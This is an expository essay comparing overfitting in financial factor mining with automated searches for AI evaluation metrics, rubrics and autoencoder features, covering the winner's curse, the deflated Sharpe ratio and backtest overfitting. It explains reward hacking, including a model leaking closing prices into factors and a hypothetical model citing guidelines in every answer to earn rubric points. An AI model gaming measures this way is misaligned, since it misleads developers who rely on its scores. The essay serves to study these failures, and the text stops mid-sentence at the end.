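# Overfitting in financial factor mining and reward hacking in learned AI evaluation

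## Mined factors, learned evaluation features and reward hacking

Factor mining is the automatic search for rules that predict the returns of stocks and other assets. A program writes many candidate rules, scores each one on past market data and keeps the best. Investment firms have worked this way for decades, and many rules that looked profitable on past data failed on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that the rules fitted chance patterns in the past data rather than lasting ones.

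AI developers now use programs to run similar searches for rules that score outputs with no answer key, such as a travel plan or a chatbot's reply, because human graders are slow and expensive. Some programs combine existing metrics or write grading criteria. Others reword the instructions for a language model that acts as grader, or pick out signals inside a model that seem to track quality. Again, the program keeps whatever does best on some set of data, often a small set of human ratings. The typical worry in this field is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the job.

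Finance researchers write about returns and evaluation researchers write about ratings, so anyone who wants to know whether the record in finance predicts that these learned scoring rules will reward the wrong thing has to combine work from both fields.

### Factors, backtests and Sharpe ratios

A factor, which traders also call an alpha, is a rule that scores assets from available data to predict their returns. *Auto-Alpha* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the rule ranks stocks against one another, so it need not predict whether the market as a whole will rise, and that it may use only information available at the time of the ranking.

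Some factors in real use are very short. Kakushadze (2016), in *101 Formulaic Alphas*, published 101 formulas belonging to the investment firm WorldQuant, 80 of them in production at the time. Number 12 on the list is

`sign(delta(volume, 1)) * (-1 * delta(close, 1))`

`delta(x, 1)` means today's value of x minus yesterday's, and `sign` turns a positive number into +1 and a negative one into −1. Suppose a stock closes at 50 one day and 48 the next, and more shares trade on the second day. The price change is −2, the formula flips it to +2, and the rise in volume multiplies it by +1. The score is +2, a signal to buy. If volume had fallen, the score would have been −2. Trading on this formula is a bet that price moves on rising volume will reverse and that moves on falling volume will continue. There may be a good economic reason for that, but a search program can find the formula without one.

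A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have done on past data. Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026), in *Report2Alpha-Bench*, built a test of language models as stock researchers, and their backtest is a fairly typical one. At each morning's open the program computes the factor for every eligible stock and sorts the stocks into ten equal groups by score. It then records how much more the five highest groups earned than the average of all ten, after subtracting the returns that the market, the industry and common styles such as company size explain. That gives one excess return per day. The Sharpe ratio reduces the whole series to a single number:

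$$S = \frac{\text{mean daily excess return}}{\text{standard deviation of daily excess returns}} \times \sqrt{250}$$

The square root annualizes the ratio, since a year has about 250 trading days. For comparison, Kakushadze's formulas had a median Sharpe ratio of 2.2 between 2010 and 2013, before trading costs.

A Sharpe ratio is a noisy estimate. Zhang and colleagues use the approximation $t \approx S\sqrt{T/250}$, where S is the Sharpe ratio, T is the number of days and t measures how far the result is from zero relative to its noise. Over their 485 test days, a Sharpe ratio of 2 corresponds to a t of about 2.79. The approximation also implies that worthless factors would have Sharpe ratios scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.72, so two or three in every thousand would reach 2 by luck. A Sharpe ratio of 2 is therefore much weaker evidence if it was found by testing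 several thousand factors than if only one was tested.

The other common score is the information coefficient, the correlation across stocks between today's factor scores and the returns that follow. Good coefficients are tiny by the standards of most fields. The median one-day rank coefficient in Cai and colleagues' library of 105 factors was 0.03.

### How a program searches for formulas

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey factor-mining methods in *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*. Each formula is built from raw fields such as price and volume, operators such as averages and ranks, and time windows. Operators can take other operators' results as input, so every formula is a tree with raw fields at the leaves. The number of possible trees is enormous, and most are implausible, unstable or near-copies of one another. The survey treats the competing search methods as versions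 of one loop that generates candidates, scores them on past data, keeps some and uses those to generate more. The methods differ mainly in how they generate the next candidate.

*EVOQUANTLAB* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses genetic programming to breed formulas, which it represents as trees. It starts with a population of trees, some of whose ingredients come from economic ideas generated by a language model. The program selects parents through small tournaments that favor higher-scoring trees. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, so it might replace the volume half of formula 12 with a piece of another formula. Mutation alters a single node, and could change the formula's one-day price change to a five-day one. Each candidate's score is its worst result over several development periods, minus a penalty for the size of the tree, so a formula that did well in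 one lucky period gets little credit.

*Generating Synergistic Formulaic Alpha Collections via Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaGen, which uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to write formulas. The network writes one symbol at a time, up to 20 symbols, and receives no reward until the formula is complete. The program then adds the new factor to a pool, refits a weight for each member, and removes the member with the smallest weight if the pool has grown too large. The reward is how well the whole pool now fits past returns. This pushes the network towards formulas that improve the pool's fit, even if other formulas predict better alone.

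Language-model agents work more like human analysts. In Report2Alpha-Bench, an agent reads a broker's research report and works through seven rounds. In each round it proposes up to 100 hypotheses, writes code for each and sees backtest results for 2022 and 2023 before the next round. Four models made 28 such runs and produced 3,897 candidate factors with working code. Factors were then selected from each run by a fixed rule, starting with the highest training Sharpe ratio. The rule excluded any factor with a ratio below 3 or with daily returns that correlated at 0.6 or more with those of a factor already chosen, which left 106 factors. Cai and colleagues report similar filtering. After a first library drawn from research reports, their agents wrote 420 implementations, of which 62 passed a language model's review, numerical checks and a person's review. They present the portfolio results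 as a retrospective illustration, not as a test on data from after the factors were discovered.

A trial is one candidate scored on the selection set, which is the data used for choosing. Fresh data are data that played no part in generating or choosing the candidate. The textbook section *The Dangers of Backtesting* explains that a researcher who adjusts a strategy after each look at the test results has turned the test data into training data. An agent that reads its own backtests does the same thing faster. Yang and colleagues conclude that the complete search history becomes part of the statistical experiment, and they give the search loop no access to the final test data.

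Inflation is the chosen candidate's score on the selection set minus its score on fresh data. Report2Alpha-Bench shows how much it can vary. Among each model's twenty best candidates by training score, those of gpt-6.1-sol averaged a Sharpe ratio of 3.93 in training and 3.24 on 2024–2025 data, an inflation of 0.69. Those of deepseek-v4.1-flash went from 3.73 to 2.29, an inflation of 1.44. On the selection set the two models' work looked almost equally good. (Both models may have read about the 2024–2025 market in their training data, so the later scores could themselves be somewhat flattering.)

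### AutoMetrics, step by step

An evaluation feature is any computed quantity used to score an AI system's output. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example of an automatic search for such features. The user supplies a task description and a small set of human-rated outputs, usually fewer than 100. The ratings can be as simple as a thumbs up or down, with no explanation of what the rater liked, so the method has to generate candidate features and test them against the ratings.

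In the **generate** step, a language model, prompted with the task and some of the human feedback, writes 17 new metrics. All are LLM judges, meaning a language model reads the output and grades it. Ten grade a single criterion each, five follow a fuller written rubric, one has worked examples in its prompt, and one has a prompt tuned by an optimiser. Each metric gets a "metric card", a short document about its purpose, workings and limits.

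**Retrieve.** In addition to the new judges, there is a bank of 48 existing metrics from the research literature. Running all of them would take too much computation, so a text-search model and then a language model compare the metric cards with the task description and select the 30 most relevant metrics. This step uses only the descriptions, not the human ratings, so it adds no trials in the sense defined above.

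**Regress.** Now the ratings come in. The program runs every remaining metric on every rated output and puts all the metrics on a common scale. Call the resulting table X, with a row per output and a column per metric, and call the list of ratings y. Ordinary regression breaks down when there are nearly as many metrics as ratings and the metrics overlap, so the method uses partial least squares. That technique looks for the weighted mix of metrics that moves most closely with the ratings:

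$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \; \mathrm{cov}(Xw,\, y)^2$$

Because every metric has the same scale, each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. The program keeps the five metrics with the largest weights in absolute value, which are those most strongly correlated with the ratings in the sample, and fits the mix again on those five. Finally, it drops any generated judge with a negative weight, since the judge's prompt was supposed to describe something good. Existing metrics may keep a negative weight because a metric such as length can properly count against conciseness.

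**Report.** The user gets the surviving metrics with their weights and correlations, and the judges' written reasoning.

AutoMetrics most resembles factor mining in its regression step, where the samples are small. Two of the tasks in the paper had 57 and 37 training ratings. With 57 ratings, a metric unrelated to quality will still show a correlation beyond ±0.13 about a third of the time. Ryan and colleagues suspect that existing metrics correlate spuriously with the ratings on small tasks, so by default the method ignores its bank of existing metrics below 80 ratings and uses only the generated judges. The tool also prints a warning when a recommended metric's correlation is not statistically significant, and the authors want domain experts to remove spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses. On held-out ratings, the finished metrics mostly agreed with people better than rival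 methods did, and the authors then used them as a reward to improve an airline-service agent.

The method also uses the human ratings both to guide how it generates judges and to choose which ones to keep, so only ratings it has never used count as fresh.

### Rubrics, judge prompts and internal features

In *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a rubric is a list of weighted criteria. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, adds up their weights, and divides by the highest possible total. For example, if a rubric has two good properties worth 5 and 3 points and one bad property worth −4, an answer with the first good property and the bad one scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

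EvoRubrics trains a model to write such rubrics, one set per question, while a second model learns to answer the questions. At each step, the program collects several answers and several rubrics, and the judge scores every pairing. A rubric earns reward for spreading the answers' scores apart, covering different aspects of quality, resembling a rubric prepared in advance, and helping the answering model revise its answers in a way that also earns credit under the prepared rubric. The reward for spread does not depend on whether the higher-scoring answers are better, so the prepared rubric is used to check that. Ding and colleagues also tried a variant without the prepared rubric, in which the rubric-writing model's reward includes no human standard. EvoRubrics trains a model rather than choosing the best rubric once, but the selection pressure is similar because every step makes the rubrics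 that scored above their group's average more likely.

AutoMetrics contains a small search over judge prompts. A prompt optimiser tries alternative instructions for the judge and keeps the version whose grades agree best with the human ratings. Each version is a trial, but only the winner enters the regression, so counting the metrics in the regression understates the number of trials.

Other searches use the language model's internal representations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the individual numbers are usually hard to interpret because each one responds to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild this list from another, often longer list in which nearly every entry must be zero. The entries in this second list are called features, and each often corresponds to a single concept, such as Arabic text or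 citations in scientific papers. To label a feature, researchers show a language model some texts that activate it strongly and some that do not, and ask what the texts in the first group have in common.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders are best used to discover unknown concepts. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, simpler methods do as well or better. Across 113 classification tasks, a classifier built on autoencoder features did not beat one built directly on the model's own representation. When researchers don't know which concept to look for, the autoencoder gives them a long list of candidates, and they can test which ones predict an outcome. The paper's examples of outcomes are readers' engagement with news headlines and partisanship in speeches to Congress. If the outcome is human ratings of answers, the same procedure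 can search for evaluation features among far more candidates than AutoMetrics has.

### How the two searches line up

| | Factor search | AutoMetrics | Rubric generation | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a formula or piece of code | a generated or existing metric | a set of weighted criteria | one internal feature |
| Score | Sharpe ratio or information coefficient | correlation with human ratings | spread, variety, likeness to a prepared rubric, use in revision | how well it predicts the ratings |
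| Selection set | past returns | usually fewer than 100 rated outputs | training questions | rated texts |
| Fresh data | later returns | ratings kept aside | unseen questions | rated texts kept aside |
| True goal | profit in real trading | outputs that serve the user | good answers | outputs of real quality |

The correspondence is good in the upper rows and gets worse towards the bottom. In finance, the fresh data come close to measuring the goal itself. Zhang, Yang and Meng chose stock research for their benchmark because its ground truth is future market data. In AI evaluation, the fresh data are normally more ratings from the same sort of people or the same judge model, so whatever distorted the earlier ratings can also distort the new ones.

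Even in finance, the two rows can differ. In a test on hourly cryptocurrency prices, Yang and colleagues found that the method with the highest information coefficient on fresh data, 0.044, did badly in simulated trading. After trading costs, its information ratio, a relative of the Sharpe ratio, was −1.87. The results differed because the coefficient leaves out trading costs, not because selection had inflated it.

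Factors and evaluation features also differ in how they are used after the search, which the table does not show. Nobody trains stocks to score well on a chosen factor, though other traders who find the same signal may make it less profitable. With a chosen evaluation feature, developers may train the AI system being evaluated to raise its score. A learned measure can therefore fail when the search selects it or later, when a system is optimised against it.

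### Spurious discovery and reward hacking are different failures

A spurious discovery is a candidate that reaches the top of the ranking by luck. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026), an independent researcher's account of some two dozen automated trading studies, describes a likely example. In the thirteenth run, a language model proposed a rule for options on QQQ, a fund that follows large technology-heavy US stocks. The rule sold a form of same-day protection against a fall in the fund, but only on Mondays and Tuesdays and only when the payment was high enough. It had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the discovery data and 3.34 on a separate validation period. Zhang had also locked away a final period that the system could open only once. In that period the ratio was 0.26, and the profit per trade was about 90% lower. Markets change, so one such test cannot fully separate luck from a real pattern that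 ended, but the validation score was based on only 43 trades, which makes luck the natural explanation.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure by exploiting a measurement flaw instead of doing what was intended. A measurement flaw is a systematic gap between what a measure rewards and what it is meant to measure, and it persists on fresh data. One run in Report2Alpha-Bench, where factors have to work at the morning's open, is an example. The model muse-spark-1.3 made a coding error and applied a filter meant for the previous day to the current day. As a result, all 210 of its candidate factors used that day's closing price, which is not known at the open. This is leakage, the use of information that would not be available in real use. Ten of the candidates scored well enough to enter the final selection before a separate check of the code removed them. Testing on fresh data would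 not have exposed the fault, because the files for 2024 and 2025 also contain closing prices and would have given the factors the same advantage. Only real trading or reading the code exposes it. Reward hacking of this kind doesn't require any intent to cheat, because a search that keeps high scorers will keep factors that exploit a flaw by accident.

A little notation makes the contrast exact. Yu, Fu and colleagues write a factor's observed score as its true predictive value plus noise. If the flaw gets a term of its own, the equation becomes

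$$\text{observed score} = \text{true value} + \text{flaw} + \text{noise}$$

A search that keeps the highest observed scores tends to pick candidates that are high on all three terms. The noise differs on fresh data, so a candidate selected because of noise will score lower, but the flaw still contributes as much as before. More data of the same kind will therefore expose a spurious discovery but not a hack. Zhang reports an example from finance, in which Gençay planted a strategy that used future prices. It had an absurd Sharpe ratio of 35, and because that score was not due to luck, it passed the deflated Sharpe ratio, a test that compares a strategy with the best result luck alone would yield over the number of trials made.

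In AI evaluation, Ding and colleagues describe hacking as a model learning shortcuts that satisfy the criteria without improving. Suppose a medical rubric gives points for citing a clinical guideline, and a model learns to cite one in every answer, relevant or not. The model would earn those points on new questions too.

The finance paper *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate defences against known flaws and luck. Its trading agents can build factors only from a fixed list of operators, which closes off known flaws because none of the operators can use future data or alter the scoring program. To guard against luck, the system sets aside a final test period and scores it once, after the search has ended. Guo and colleagues also point out that an automated search can compound a leak, because the false success enters the agent's records as a precedent and later proposals build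 on it.

### Three predictions and three views

The finance record might support three separate predictions about learned evaluation, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest prediction is that trying more candidates should widen the gap between the selection score and the fresh score by some unspecified amount. If this holds, the feature chosen from thousands of autoencoder features should drop more in score on new ratings than the judge chosen from 17, other things being equal. *The Dangers of Backtesting* makes the equivalent claim for investment strategies, and adds that a fairly small number of trials is enough to find a spuriously good one.

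A stronger version of the prediction is that the size of the gap should follow from the noise in the scores and the number of independent trials. An evaluator could then calculate the likely inflation in advance and subtract it. But independent trials are hard to count. Two formulas that differ only in using a 20-day or a 21-day window are hardly two trials. In Report2Alpha-Bench, the average correlation between candidates from the same round ranged from 0.31 for one model to 0.62 for another, so equal numbers of candidates did not mean equal numbers of distinct ideas. Zhang's system in *Hard to Fool* rejects near-duplicates before they can count as trials. Ryan and colleagues chose partial least squares partly because metrics for the same task tend to overlap heavily, which suggests that 30 metrics in the regression amount to well under 30 independent trials. The weaker prediction, that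 the gap widens with search, could therefore hold even if the size of the gap can't be calculated.

The remaining prediction is that search should favour candidates that exploit flaws. This could happen even with no gap between results on old and fresh data. If a flaw offers a bigger advantage than candidates can reach without it, the top of the ranking will fill up with candidates that use it. In one of Zhang's studies, on short-term bets about the price of bitcoin, only one of 138 hypotheses passed the formal test, and it used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict. This is only one case, and the flaw was leakage, which a careful researcher can find by checking dates, unlike flaws in human ratings or a judge model's preferences.

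There are three views on how far the lessons of factor mining apply to learned AI evaluation. The first is that mined factors and learned measures fail for the same reason, the winner's curse, which is the upward bias in the score of whichever candidate scored best. The second is that finance is a poor guide, because machine-learning researchers have reused the same evaluation data for years with little harm. The third is that reward hacking is a different failure, caused by flaws in the measure itself that neither fresh data nor a count of trials will reveal.

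## The view that both fail because the best of many noisy scores is picked

The winner's curse is easiest to measure when every candidate is worthless. If a program scores a hundred such candidates on limited data and keeps the best, the winning score will almost certainly be well above zero. The winner's expected score on fresh data is zero, so all of its original score was inflation.

The argument is the same for trading rules scored on five years of prices and for metrics scored on 80 human ratings. In both cases, how much the best score is inflated depends on the number of candidates, how noisy each score is and how similar the candidates are. If nothing else matters, an evaluator can use the formulas from finance to calculate how much of a learned metric's score is luck.

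### The expected best of N worthless candidates

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated the size of the effect for Sharpe ratios in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. They assumed that the N scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Dividing every score by s reduces the problem to finding the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

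The answer uses the function Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a share and returns the corresponding z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of draws fall below 2.33.

A natural first guess for the highest draw is the level a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), which one draw in N exceeds on average. But in about 37% of searches no draw exceeds it, and in the rest one or more do, sometimes by a lot. To average over these cases, take a slightly higher level, c = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), where e is about 2.718. The expected number of draws above this level is 1/e instead of 1. Call the distance between the two levels b. Far out in the tail, the normal distribution thins almost exponentially, so the expected number of draws above a + bx is roughly $e^{-x}$. The highest draw is below a + bx only if all N draws are, and the probability of that is

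$$P(\max \le a + bx) \approx \left(1 - \frac{e^{-x}}{N}\right)^{N} \approx \exp(-e^{-x})$$

This is the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. Its mean is γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The highest draw is therefore a + γb on average. Since b = c − a, this gives

$$K(N) = (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,c$$

and the expected best score is s × K(N). For 100 candidates the two levels are 2.33 and 2.68, and K(100) is 2.53. (The exact value is 2.51, so the approximation is good enough.)

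For a worthless strategy with y years of returns, the standard error of the annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1/√y. Over five years that is 0.45, so the best of 100 worthless independent strategies has an expected measured Sharpe ratio of 0.45 × 2.53, or about 1.1.

For metrics, a suitable score is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same outputs. It equals the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If a metric has nothing to do with the human ratings and there are no ties, the standard error of tau over n outputs is

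$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

By default, AutoMetrics starts to use its bank of existing metrics at 80 ratings, where the standard error of tau is 0.076. The best of 100 worthless independent metrics has an expected tau of 0.076 × 2.53, or about 0.19. That is two and a half standard errors above zero, which would pass the usual significance test for a single metric.

| Worthless candidates | K(N) | Best Sharpe ratio, five years | Best tau, 80 ratings |
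|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.29 |

Much of the inflation in the best score comes from the first ten candidates. After that, K(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so increasing the search from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected best score by only about half.

### How much data a search needs

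Bailey and colleagues also turn the formula around to find how long a backtest has to be for a given number of trials. Over y years the expected best worthless Sharpe ratio is K(N)/√y. Set this equal to the highest ratio S that an investor is willing to see from luck, and solve for y:

$$y_{\min} = \left(\frac{K(N)}{S}\right)^{2} < \frac{2\ln N}{S^{2}}$$

This is the minimum backtest length. For S = 1, two years of data allow about 7 independent trials and five years allow 45. The simpler bound on the right is loose, since for 45 trials it gives 7.6 years instead of 5. Recording prices more often within the same years doesn't help, because the noise in an annualized Sharpe ratio near zero depends on the number of years, not the number of observations.

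Bailey and colleagues write that a researcher with five years of data who runs more than 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to produce a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. That is too strong, because at 45 trials the best ratio averages 1 and exceeds 1 in a little under half of searches. At 100 trials, it exceeds 1 in about 72% of searches. Elsewhere they are more careful, calling the minimum length of data a necessary but not sufficient condition for avoiding overfitting.

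The same algebra works for ratings. When the number of outputs, n, is more than a few dozen, the standard error of tau is close to 2/(3√n). To keep the expected highest tau among 100 worthless metrics down to 0.1, an evaluator would need nearly 290 ratings, about three times the most that AutoMetrics usually gets.

### Candidates that resemble one another

All of these numbers assume independent candidates, and real searches are full of near-copies. Bailey and colleagues accept that this makes their estimate conservative.

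Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, suggests a simple model that may describe many strategy searches better, in which every pair of candidates has the same correlation ρ. Each candidate's noise then has a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it can't help one candidate beat another, and it averages out to zero over many samples. Only the candidate's own part, with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ), contributes to the winner's luck, so the expected best becomes

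$$s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;K(N)$$

For 100 worthless candidates over five years, the expected best Sharpe ratio would fall from 1.13 to 0.94 at an average correlation of 0.31 and to 0.70 at 0.62, the two averages from Report2Alpha-Bench. Correlation reduces the inflation, but only very high correlation makes it negligible.

Another approach is to estimate how many independent candidates the search was equivalent to and use that number as N. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) reports searches in which language models proposed about a hundred trading strategies each, and estimates that each hundred amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns. With N = 7, the expected best over five years is about 0.62.

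Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices, about four years, and tried 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in entry day, holding period, stop-loss level and direction. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, even though the prices contained no pattern to find. For 8,800 independent rules, the formula gives an expected best ratio of about 1.9. The best of roughly 100 independent rules would average 1.27, although this was a single run and luck could account for part of the difference.

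The choice of N can determine whether a strategy passes. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) covers 2,304 backtested variants of a strategy, which a clustering method reduced to 9 independent groups. For 9 trials, the luck benchmark was a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.11, slightly above the strategy's 0.09. If the variants had counted as 2,304 independent trials with the same spread of scores, the benchmark would have been about 0.25. The strategy fails either way, but by a much wider margin with 2,304 trials.

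### When some candidates are good

A search in which every candidate is worthless is a limiting case of a more general problem, which Smith and Winkler (2006) describe in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because taking the highest estimate favors options whose errors happened to be positive. Even with only three options, all truly worth zero, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

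The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because a clearly better option can be picked without a lucky score. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this effect came from a faulty simulation, but the figures in their 2007 correction show the same pattern.

A simple version of the effect uses the notation above. Suppose the candidates' true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The observed scores then have a spread of √(σ² + s²), and the best of them is expected to reach

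$$\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+s^{2}}\;K(N)$$

On average, a fraction σ²/(σ² + s²) of that score is real and the rest is luck. If real differences are as large as the noise, the best of 100 strategies over five years will have an observed Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 and a true one of about 0.8. Luck has doubled the winner's score, but the search has still found a strategy much better than the typical candidate. Testing more strategies raises both the real part and the luck. The winner's curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winner's score, but it casts doubt on the choice of winner only if noise is large compared with the real differences.

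Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the decision maker starts with a belief about how good the options are likely to be and pulls every estimate towards it, pulling noisier estimates more strongly. They describe this as disciplined skepticism. Pav compared a method of this sort, the James–Stein estimator, with simply subtracting the amount by which luck is expected to inflate the best score. The James–Stein estimator pulls each score towards the average of all the scores, by an amount based on how widely they spread. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 strategies whose true values were normally distributed, subtraction corrected too much and the James–Stein estimate was close to unbiased. Subtraction did better when the true values took only two levels. To correct a learned metric's score, an evaluator would therefore need some idea of how the quality of the candidate metrics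 varies, as well as how many there were.

### Three tests for a lucky winner

The econometrician White proposed an early formal test for this problem in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000). White defines data snooping as using the same data more than once for inference or for choosing a model, and argues that it is almost unavoidable with time series because there is usually only one history to study. The reality check tests whether the best rule in a search beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. It resamples the historical record many times and, in each resample, recalculates every rule's performance minus that rule's average performance in the real data, which removes any real advantage. The highest value in each resample shows what luck alone can produce, and the researcher compares the real winner with the distribution of these highest values. The results of all the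 rules for a given day are resampled together, which preserves the correlations between rules, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate the number of independent trials. The researcher does need to keep the results of every rule, including the failures.

The deflated Sharpe ratio needs less information. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for selection among many trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The researcher first counts the trials N and calculates the variance V of their Sharpe ratios. The luck benchmark is then R₀ = √V × K(N). The last step is to measure how far the winner is above the benchmark, relative to the noise in its own ratio:

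$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{R-R_0}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1-gR+(k-1)R^{2}/4}{T-1}}$$

R is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (before annualizing), ε is its standard error, and T is the number of periods. The skewness g measures whether returns lean towards large losses or large gains, and the kurtosis k measures how common extreme returns are. A strategy that only matches the luck benchmark gets 0.5, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

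Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the test to a hundred trading strategies that a language model had written for large US stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. The system recorded 102 trials. The best strategy had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.69, which beat holding all the stocks. The luck benchmark was 1.21, close to the 1.13 of the worked example, which also had about a hundred candidates and five years of data. The deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, so the strategy failed the test. Its Sharpe ratio over the next four years was 0.18.

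With little data, the test can become impossible to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 test days and a record of 545 trials. The luck benchmark for those numbers is a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, and none of the paper's strategies came close. Most of the recorded trials were not scored by Sharpe ratio, so the paper calculated V from the theoretical noise of a Sharpe ratio instead of the observed spread.

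In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) check directly whether scoring best on some of the data predicts doing well on the rest.

1. Put the returns of all N candidates in a table, with a row per period and a column per candidate.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, typically 16.
3. Take every possible way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
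4. For each choice, find the best candidate on the chosen half and see where it ranks on the other half.
5. Calculate how often the winner ranks in the bottom half of the candidates. That share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

The share should average about one half if the candidates are all worthless and independent, and should be close to zero if the search reliably finds better candidates. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when the share exceeds 0.05. The procedure works with any performance score that can be computed on part of the data, and without knowledge of how the candidates work. It would also work on a table with a row for each rated output and a column for each metric.

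A candidate can rank well and still perform badly, though. In Gençay's search of 102 trials, the estimated probability of overfitting was only 0.01 because the winner consistently ranked well against the other candidates. Most of those candidates were losing money, so a good rank among them meant little.

### Beyond finance, and why automation matters

These derivations don't depend on anything specific to markets, as several authors have noted. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, call backtest overfitting an instance of multiple testing, a familiar problem across the sciences. They give the example of a headache pill that doesn't work but has a 5% chance of passing a trial. If the maker varies the color, taste and shape and tests each version separately, about one version in 20 will pass.

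Gençay brings the argument closest to AI evaluation, writing that any agent that searches through solutions and reports its own best result is subject to the same inflation. His examples are coding agents scored on the tasks they practiced on and research agents that report their best hypothesis. For a coding agent, he suggests keeping a separate test set out of its reach and judging its result there in light of how many patches it tried on the visible tests. He has not tried this design outside trading, so the extension rests on the problems' shared structure, not on an experiment. Extending the argument to a program that writes metrics is a further small step, since such a program also generates candidates, scores them on limited data and keeps the best.

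The case is stronger for automated searches than for human researchers, partly because programs try more candidates. Math Investor's *Backtest overfitting and the post-hoc probability fallacy* describes financial software that searches millions or even billions of parameter settings. Language-model agents test fewer candidates, but Gençay points out that an agent can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results.

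Because K(N) grows so slowly, losing track of the trials may do more harm than adding to them. Suppose a researcher with five years of data runs 100 tests but reports only one. The correct luck benchmark is a Sharpe ratio of 1.13, but readers will use zero, the expected result of one worthless test. Reporting 1,000 trials after running 10,000 is a much smaller mistake, since readers will use 1.46 when the benchmark should be 1.73. A rough count is therefore good enough, but omitting the count is a serious problem. Bailey and colleagues compare unreported trials to an old fraud in which an adviser emails a large list of people, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the adviser drops those who got the wrong forecast and repeats the split with the rest. If the list starts with 1,024 people, after ten months one of them will have received ten correct forecasts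 in a row without knowing about the other 1,023 recipients.

The number of trials in an automated search can go unrecorded even when no one intends to deceive, as can happen with the judge prompts that AutoMetrics tries and discards. But a program can record every trial more reliably than a person. Gençay's system lets the agent test strategies only through one channel, which logs each test.

### Noise that fresh data would average out

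All of this assumes that the errors in the scores are noise, and that the noise in fresh data is unrelated to the noise in the selection set. The second assumption can fail in finance. Bailey and colleagues show that if returns tend to reverse after a good run, an overfitted strategy has negative rather than zero expected returns on later data. The winner's score then falls further than the formula predicts.

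For AI evaluation, the first part is the bigger worry. With 8,000 ratings instead of 80, the expected best tau among 100 worthless metrics drops from 0.19 to about 0.02. But suppose the human raters tend to prefer longer answers, whether or not the length helps, and a length metric has a tau of 0.19 with their ratings for that reason alone. Its tau would still be about 0.19 with 8,000 ratings from the same people. Correcting for the number of trials wouldn't help either, because the luck benchmark falls as the data grow, so the length metric would pass more easily with 8,000 ratings than with 80. Similarly, the strategy that Gençay planted with access to future prices did even better on later data, with a Sharpe ratio of 51.5.

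## The view that reusing evaluation data in machine learning does little harm

The textbook rule in machine learning is to score a finished model on the test set once, but thousands of groups score their models on the same few public test sets, read one another's papers and copy whatever scored well. If the winner's curse did as much damage in machine learning as it does in trading, the best published scores would be badly inflated. Researchers who checked with fresh data found much less inflation than they had expected. They weren't writing about factor mining, but their results are the best reason to doubt that overfitting does as much harm in AI evaluation as it has in finance.

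### Two checks with fresh data

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. After researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for them in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, repeated the original labeling procedures as closely as they could, and scored existing models on the new sets.

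Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. That looks like severe overfitting, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. A straight line fits the scores well:

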